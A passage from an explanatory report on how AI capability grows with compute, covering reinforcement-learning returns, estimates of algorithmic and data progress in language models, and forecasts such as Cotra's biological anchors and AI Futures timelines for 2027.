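The version with shorter answers is 17 points ahead at 4,000 hours but falls behind at around 35,000 hours. A different starting rate would move the crossing point. Fitting a curve early would be of limited help, because at 4,000 hours the slower version has made only an eighth of its eventual gain, too little to show where it will level off.

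The ceiling also depends on the supply of tasks, since these runs trained on the same problems repeatedly. *RLVE* (2025) continued training a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score by 0.49 points, while 1,100 GPU-hours from the same starting point on new tasks that adapted to the model's level raised it by 3.37 points. This suggests that the ceiling came at least partly from the tasks.

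It is debatable whether such tasks are an added resource or a better method. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that this depends on where the tasks come from. Paying people to build many tasks is more like buying a resource, while writing a program that generates them is more like algorithmic progress. The post reports that the supply of useful tasks was limiting reinforcement learning more than the supply of compute at the time.

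### More training or longer thinking

A developer can improve a reasoning model's answers by training it more or by letting it think longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives the same gain as 100 times as much thinking.

The estimate comes mainly from the slopes of o1's two charts, each of which covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. More thinking raised accuracy on AIME from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More training raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. At roughly half the slope, training would need about four tenfold increases instead of two to go from 20 to 80 percent. A later OpenAI chart showed a similar result: accuracy rose from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training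 compute.

At this rate, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model's performance about as much as reasoning with three times as many tokens. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to perform equally well. That fits the estimate, but o3 may also have had better training methods and a better pre-trained model. Redwood Research guessed that o3's pre-trained model was newer than o1's.

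As with Hex programs, which option takes less compute depends on how much people will use the model. Early reinforcement learning also used very little compute. Increasing it from 1 to 10 percent of pre-training compute raises total training compute by only 9 percent, but once it equals pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that the period of gains from little extra compute is nearly over, and attributes the poor returns partly to how little the model learns from each attempt. It may receive only one right-or-wrong mark for a long answer, whereas pre-training corrects its prediction of every token.

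Ord also estimates that matching the jump between two GPT generations, each trained with about 100 times the compute of the last, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure is much less certain, because Ord assumes that 100 times the pre-training is worth 1,000 times the thinking, partly on the basis of Jones's Hex experiments. Jones found that ten times the training replaced 15 times the search, so 100 times the training would replace 225 times. That rate would reduce the million to about 50,000, but applying a result from a board game to language models is still a large extrapolation.

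Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer thinking is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it points out that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the burden of long answers may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. It also argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that it could not do before with any amount of thinking. If so, longer thinking cannot replace reinforcement learning for those tasks.

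### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. If it only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, pre-training sets the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but coverage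 with 256 attempts fell.

Training can raise a model's accuracy with one attempt while lowering its coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose the original model has a 20 percent chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 1 percent chance of solving another, and training changes these to 90 percent and zero. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 10.5 to 45 percent, but average coverage with 256 attempts falls from 96 to 50 percent.

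Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that the original models usually produced at least one sound solution. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing hardly ever works. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

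Studies of longer training reached a different conclusion. ProRL (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and reported solutions that the original model had not found. The gains were clearest on puzzles that the original model had handled poorly. A related report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), gives improvements of 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Large gains in accuracy alone do not show that training produced new solutions, since Yue and colleagues also found such gains.

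Stronger evidence comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model could not solve in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all of them. If it had started with even a 0.1 percent chance of solving each puzzle per attempt, it would have solved about 12 percent of them before training. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent did better in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen. But the original model might still overtake the agent with more attempts, since Yue and colleagues often saw this happen only at numbers much higher than sixteen.

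*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same training raised coverage on one task and lowered it on another. Coverage here is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. After a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, its coverage rose from 34 to 51 percent on a planning task called BoxNet. Its coverage fell on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, although its single-attempt accuracy improved. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

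The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7 percent of its answers followed a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies were probably rare before training rather than absent. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen coverage as well as narrow it, so wider coverage is not proof of a new strategy.

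Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an analysis in which reinforcement learning materially changed fewer than 3 percent of token choices, and always towards one of the original model's five most likely options. The survey treats this as evidence that the training cannot extend a model's abilities. But a solution can be very unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 percent, the model will solve the problem 36 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities in this way, by improving skills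 the model already has until it can combine them.

This would also explain why the starting model matters so much. The survey concludes that the training mostly improves reliability where a model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Far beyond that limit, every attempt fails, so the model has nothing to learn from. Outside help can raise the limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a model received guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond its limit, followed by reinforcement learning, and its results improved with both one attempt and 256. Some of that gain presumably came from the teacher's knowledge rather than from reinforcement learning.

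### Spending and returns by 2026

The compute used for reinforcement learning grew very quickly from a low starting point. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost $202,000 to rent and was 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. In July 2025, the AI company xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

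Laboratories seldom publish exactly how much computing they use for reinforcement learning, and outside estimates differ widely. Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much computing as GPT-4's pre-training, while Ord thought it took much less than pre-training. Redwood Research also expected at least the next two or three tenfold increases in this computing to each bring about as much improvement as earlier ones.

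Results from 2026 partly support that expectation. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April that scores on the training tasks for its Muse Spark model rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Cheng and colleagues tested this relation on much smaller runs of their own. They fitted a logarithmic curve and Khatri's S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps, where the two were almost identical, and then continued training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the one also trained on programming began to level off, in line with the S-shaped curve. Forecasts for mathematics were accurate in both runs, but those for programming and planning were much less reliable.

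## How much of language models' progress came from resources and how much from ideas

Chess researchers could run a 1990s engine on a modern computer, but nobody seems to have trained a 2012 language model on a 2023 budget. The run would cost a great deal and produce a poor model. Researchers therefore mostly infer the contribution of better methods from released models. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Over roughly a decade, that reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000.

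### Efficiency as a residual

Nobody can observe the quality of an algorithm directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to assume that

capability = A × training compute

and to calculate A by dividing capability by compute. Like the economists' multiplier, A is a residual, so it includes everything that compute does not explain.

Ho's team used a more detailed version of the same idea. They collected 231 models that researchers had tested on standard collections of text, and started from the Chinchilla formula. They then supposed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

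L = A/(N · e^(a·t))^α + B/(D · e^(b·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. A and B are now constants, as in the original formula. If recent models have a lower loss than their size and data would predict, the fitted values of a and b are higher. Compute is proportional to N × D, so its efficiency grows at the rate a + b. At a combined rate of 1.04, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2/1.04 years, or about 0.67 years (eight months).

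The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Because the difference compounds, halving every 14 months gives a 210-fold gain over nine years, while halving every 5 months gives a 3.2-million-fold gain. The paper calls its 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The paper applies the figure to 2014–2023, though later papers usually quote it for 2012–2023.

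Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Because the two gains multiply, researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale. A million is 6 factors of ten and 22,000 is 4.3, so compute accounts for 6 of the 10.3 factors of ten, or 58 percent of the growth in effective compute.

The paper also divides the improvement in performance itself between resources and ideas. As with Rebel and Stockfish, the split depends on which change is counted first, so the team averaged over all possible orders, a method called the Shapley value. Larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, depending on the models compared. Their share was 59 percent between a simple network from 2012 and a better one from 2016. It was 93 percent between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, because spending on compute had grown so quickly.

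### When developers choose compute to suit their methods

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that they don't, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

The resulting error could be in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If a laboratory with better methods is already ahead and sees no need for a huge dataset, the fit overestimates that progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45 percent a year appeared as 16.5 percent when the quality of methods and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93 percent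 when the correlation was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments with a fixed method put the data exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho's team estimated about 0.04. The calculation divides the yearly improvement by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the estimated rate of progress nine times too high. Efficiency that seemed to triple every year would then grow by about 13 percent a year.

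That correction is probably too large, and Whitfill describes it as a first pass. Ho's team left out E, the loss that no model can remove, because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Leaving E out makes the exponent smaller, as it does in Kaplan's formula. It should also make the estimate of yearly improvement smaller, so the ratio between the two may still be about right. When the team put E back, the halving time hardly changed.

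A partial remedy is to measure the returns to compute only among models with the same recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, and assumed that

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Once k is known, b measures the quality of the methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The calculation relies on just twelve models to estimate k, and it assumes that k is the same at every scale and for every method.

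### Rebuilding the old methods

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, usually with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Gain in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising the values before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
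| The AdamW optimiser instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| A newer way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function, which transforms the values inside the network | 1.17 times |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 times |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05 times |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four of them predicted that reversing all four would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues tried it, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the Model T. Testing one old part in a new system can therefore exaggerate the value of its replacement.

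Before transformers, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, brought the total gain to 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain is 290 times as large.

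The team then asked whether the gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and early-style transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million to at most 29 million parameters. As compute grew, the two kinds of transformer improved at almost the same rate, while the LSTMs improved more slowly.

### Two curves with different slopes

The fitted curves for the early-style transformer and the LSTM are

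transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

where C is training compute in FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the transformer's loss is 1.873 above the minimum of 1.9. To match it, the LSTM needs (39.7/1.873)^(1/0.067) FLOP, which is about 6.2 × 10¹⁹, or 62 times as much. The table repeats the calculation at other scales.

| Transformer's compute | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
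|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 14 times |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 62 times |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 280 times |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 times |

Neither method changes from row to row, but every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5. If developers adopt the transformer and then only enlarge their training runs, a researcher who compares each year's models with LSTMs will record steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody has had a new idea since the first year. In his February 2026 forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes therefore regards the eight-month halving time as mostly an artefact of how Ho's team measured progress.

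The choice of reference method matters just as much. Suppose developers add a mixture-of-experts design that halves the compute needed at every scale. Its gain over the ordinary transformer is 2 in every row, while its gain over the LSTM rises 4.5-fold from one row to the next. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing at its historical rate, the same series of models improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. A fast rate of improvement measured against an obsolete network therefore does not guarantee improvement over today's models.

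Compute alone does not explain the growing gain, since an LSTM with the same compute would have fallen further and further behind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this dependence with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of A and compute. If A is 1,000 and compute is 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use it, while doubling compute raises capability to 40,000. If A had stayed at 100, doubling compute would have raised capability only to 20,000.

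### From tiny models to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The last column shows each change's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's split between model size and data | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
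| All the other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The two largest gains depend on scale and together make up 88 percent of the reconstructed total. That total is still below the estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, which the reconstruction leaves out, could explain the gap, as could many small improvements or errors in either estimate.

Progress has been much slower for developers with little compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. Using an earlier version of the paper, Forethought compared the 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, as compute actually grew, with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain also came from the transformer.

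The total is very uncertain because the largest experiments used only around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the curves have to be extended by about five powers of ten to reach the computing budgets of 2023. If the difference between the LSTM's slope and the transformer's were 25 percent smaller than estimated, the total would fall to 485, and if it were 25 percent larger, the total would rise to 35,860. The version Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gave 6,930 for the same period, about twice the latest figure.

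The LSTM's slope may also be too low. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Hestness and colleagues found similar slopes for different designs in several fields, but that was in 2017, when the transformer was brand new. A later study of speech recognition, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. This makes it fairly credible that the slopes differ, even if the figure of 352 is not credible.

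The figure of 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction uses the original constants in the Chinchilla formula. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4. The calculation also assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models. On the other hand, the paper may underestimate how much progress depends on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, while Forethought cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another of a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with compute.

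### Why record-breaking models and small models give opposite impressions

Released models avoid the problem of extrapolating from tiny ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of the MMLU exam questions, and fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

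where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100 percent. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent, or from 90 to 95 percent. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures lasting differences between companies, and the remainder belongs to the individual model.

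Each term in the fit can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute. After adjusting for compute and developer, models from the last period, which began in mid-2024, scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first, which ended in September 2023. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Developers differed even more. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Even within one company and period, a model near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

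The next table applies the fit to two comparisons. The first tracks the best score, which rose from 30.2 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 percent for GPT-4.5. The second tracks the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Effects are in log-odds and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Best score | Smallest model above 15% |
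|---|---|---|
| Change in training compute | About 5,000 times as much | About a fiftieth |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In Mertens and colleagues' regression, compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, while better methods and data account for all of the improvement in small models. These results are compatible because the two comparisons select models differently. The record at the frontier usually goes to a developer with an enormous budget. The other comparison looks for the smallest model that reaches a fixed score, so it selects cases where compute fell and something else kept the score from falling. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed for a score of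 15 percent fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

The frontier result relies on outside estimates of compute for GPT-4.5 and other models whose compute is undisclosed, though compute remained the main factor when the team left those models out. The result also depends on using the same slope for small and large models. A separate fit to the 61 largest models from major developers gives a slope of only 0.47 and a period effect of 0.80. The same formula then puts shared progress at a factor of about 51 instead of 7.5. Sixty-one models are too few for a precise estimate, but this fit suggests ideas may have contributed more at the frontier than the headline figure implies.

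A single test also gives a narrow view. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11 instead of 7.5, and individual models differed much more. Some of Microsoft's lead may come from training data that closely resembles exam questions, and the regression cannot separate that from a generally better method. The team also excluded reasoning models because nobody had published how much compute their reasoning used. Because of this exclusion and a data cutoff of March 2025, the study doesn't cover most of the progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

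### Better data as the larger part of the residual

All these residuals can include gains from better training data, even when researchers call them "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of this progress. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, although their designs and training setups are almost identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of artificial text about mathematics, programming and factual questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose whole education has been preparation for one exam.

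Developers spend heavily on data, which suggests they think it matters. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-made training data, at around $1 billion each. But this spending does not show how much the data improved the models, and Millidge presented the argument as a judgement from experience. Millidge also proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, an experiment that Patel and Han later ran.

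The gains that Patel and Han found, 12.0 times from newer data and 3.7 times from newer designs, also overlapped. Their product is 44, but when Patel and Han changed data and design together, efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, they suggest that very small models benefit unusually from clean text because they have little capacity to waste, while large ones can absorb poorer text. But many design improvements help only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. Data's lead over design may therefore be smaller for frontier models. However, Patel and Han did not test artificial text or answers written by experts, which could increase that lead.

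Byrnes reaches a similar view by a different route. Apart from the transformer itself, the post estimates, changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

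| Source of the saving | Guess |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning methods | 5 times |
| Programming that uses the chips more fully | 2.5 times |

A 600-fold saving in seven years means the cost halved every nine months, very close to the rate Ho's team found for compute. But part of that saving comes from cheaper hardware. Without it, the saving is 100-fold, or slightly less than a doubling every year. Byrnes guessed the individual numbers to fit the total, so they show that data could plausibly have played a large role, but they don't measure how large.

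Small models need less training compute partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation makes small models look more efficient than they would be if a developer had to start from nothing. It probably explains part of the large fall in compute that Mertens and colleagues found.

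### What the estimates have in common

Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI essay, now thinks that software improves by about a factor of 10 a year when post-training (everything after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning) is included. His 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50. Over five years, the low end would compound to a factor of 32 and the high end to more than 300 million.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
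|---|---|---|
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public data and designs in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods, without better data, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training methods and data, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 times |
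| Ho and colleagues | Scores on 38 tests, including some reasoning models | About 6 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | About 10 times |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues is based on a 7.5-fold gain over 1.6 years, the time between the middles of the two periods. The estimates mostly rise as they include more kinds of improvement and more recent models, so they differ partly because they count different things. Even so, a tenfold yearly gain is hard to explain. Ho points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though the two designs are not very different. Better data and gains that grow with scale could each explain part of that difference, but he is not convinced that together they explain all of it.

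Studies agree more about the source of the gains. In both studies that compare compute with methods over several years, compute accounts for more than half of the improvement in the best models. Small changes to the transformer have added little. Much of the rest came from better data or from a few changes that helped more as compute budgets grew. So if compute had stopped growing in 2017, efficiency would probably have improved much more slowly than the higher rates in the table.

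### Gains without more training compute

GPT-5 is a difficult case for these methods. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues it scored 2.65 with long reasoning, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

The studies of pre-training leave out this kind of improvement, and Mertens and colleagues removed reasoning models from their data. A formula that includes only training compute attributes the whole difference to better software. With a slope of 0.168, a gain of 0.56 implies that software improved by a factor of e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28, in roughly half a year. The factor is slightly larger because GPT-5 used less compute.

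Some of that factor comes from new ideas about how to train models to reason, and some from better tasks and data, which Ho considers a more likely explanation for the past year's gains than methods that improve with scale. But GPT-5 also writes much more before it answers, and thinking time is a resource. If a study leaves test-time compute out of its inputs, it will count the benefit of longer thinking as an improvement in methods. Epoch AI's estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute has the same problem, because those models also cost more to run. To separate the gains from ideas and resources, researchers would need scores for old and new models at several equal amounts of thinking, along with the compute used in each stage of training, which laboratories rarely publish.

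## What forecasters conclude from returns to resources

Forecasters use the returns to resources to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing all the work of an AI researcher. The basic calculation has four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Project the growth of a resource, usually training compute. This assumes that developers will keep finding the money, chips and power.
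2. Multiply compute by the expected gain from better methods to get effective compute. This assumes that methods will keep improving at their past rate, whatever happens to compute.
3. Convert effective compute into performance with a measured return. This assumes that the curve keeps its slope beyond the data.
4. Read off the date at which performance reaches a threshold. This assumes that a system above the threshold can really do the work in question.

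*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a return of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score based on many tests, each time compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. Fivefold yearly growth in compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 5, or 10.5 points a year, and methods that triple in efficiency each year add another 7.1. At that pace, models would reach a threshold 50 points above the current best in a little under three years, or in seven years if compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate.

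### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI summarises the six estimates, or anchors, and the weight Cotra gave each.

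| Anchor | Compute needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| All nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

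The remaining 10 percent of the probability covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. The three estimates for a brain-sized network differ in how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. The model needs between a second and a quarter of an hour for short tasks, and between 12 days and 32 years for long ones.

Cotra then projected how much computing developers could afford. From 2025, the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, spending would double every two years up to a limit, and methods would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, or ten billion over 25 years. The projection gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as the median date and moved it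 to 2040 two years later.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with more recent figures from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected methods to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the measured rate was about 200 percent. She had spent the least time on this part and relied mainly on the study of AlexNet's successors, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed an even slower rate, reasoning that researchers can tune a method to a narrow test more easily than to a transformative task.

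Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year in the newer figures, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. Reaching a trillion times the effective compute of 2020 would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the newer one. Correcting only the rate at which methods improve gives 8.3-fold growth and 13 years. The anchors, the estimates of compute needed, matter less than the growth rate, because at 10.7-fold growth a thousandfold error in them moves the date by only three years.

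With the newer figures, a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of around 2030. It is too early to check that date. The corrected forecast multiplies growth in compute by a threefold yearly gain from better methods, as if the two were independent. The threefold figure comes from comparing released models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain depended on compute growing at the same time. If growth in compute slowed, the gain from methods would probably shrink too, and the date would be delayed by more than the slowdown in compute alone would cause.

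### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, bases its forecasts on tests of AI systems rather than on the brain. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates this length by how long the tasks take a person. The model extends the trend as effective compute grows, then adjusts it for a possible slowdown in the growth of resources and for AI's own contribution to research.

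In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate from the speed-up that AI gives programmers, minus one, rather than from task length, because nobody knows what task length would allow a company to do without human programmers. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months. After two years the excess is 8, and programmers are nine times as fast as they would be without AI.

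Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. It uses several methods to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would do better with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

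| What the method extends | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

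In the update, all the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

The dates in the table agree fairly well, but much of the evidence comes from one company, so the methods could all be wrong for the same reason. Most of the methods extend a trend over time without a separate term for compute. Compute was growing very quickly in the years these trends cover, so extending them assumes that it will keep growing that quickly.

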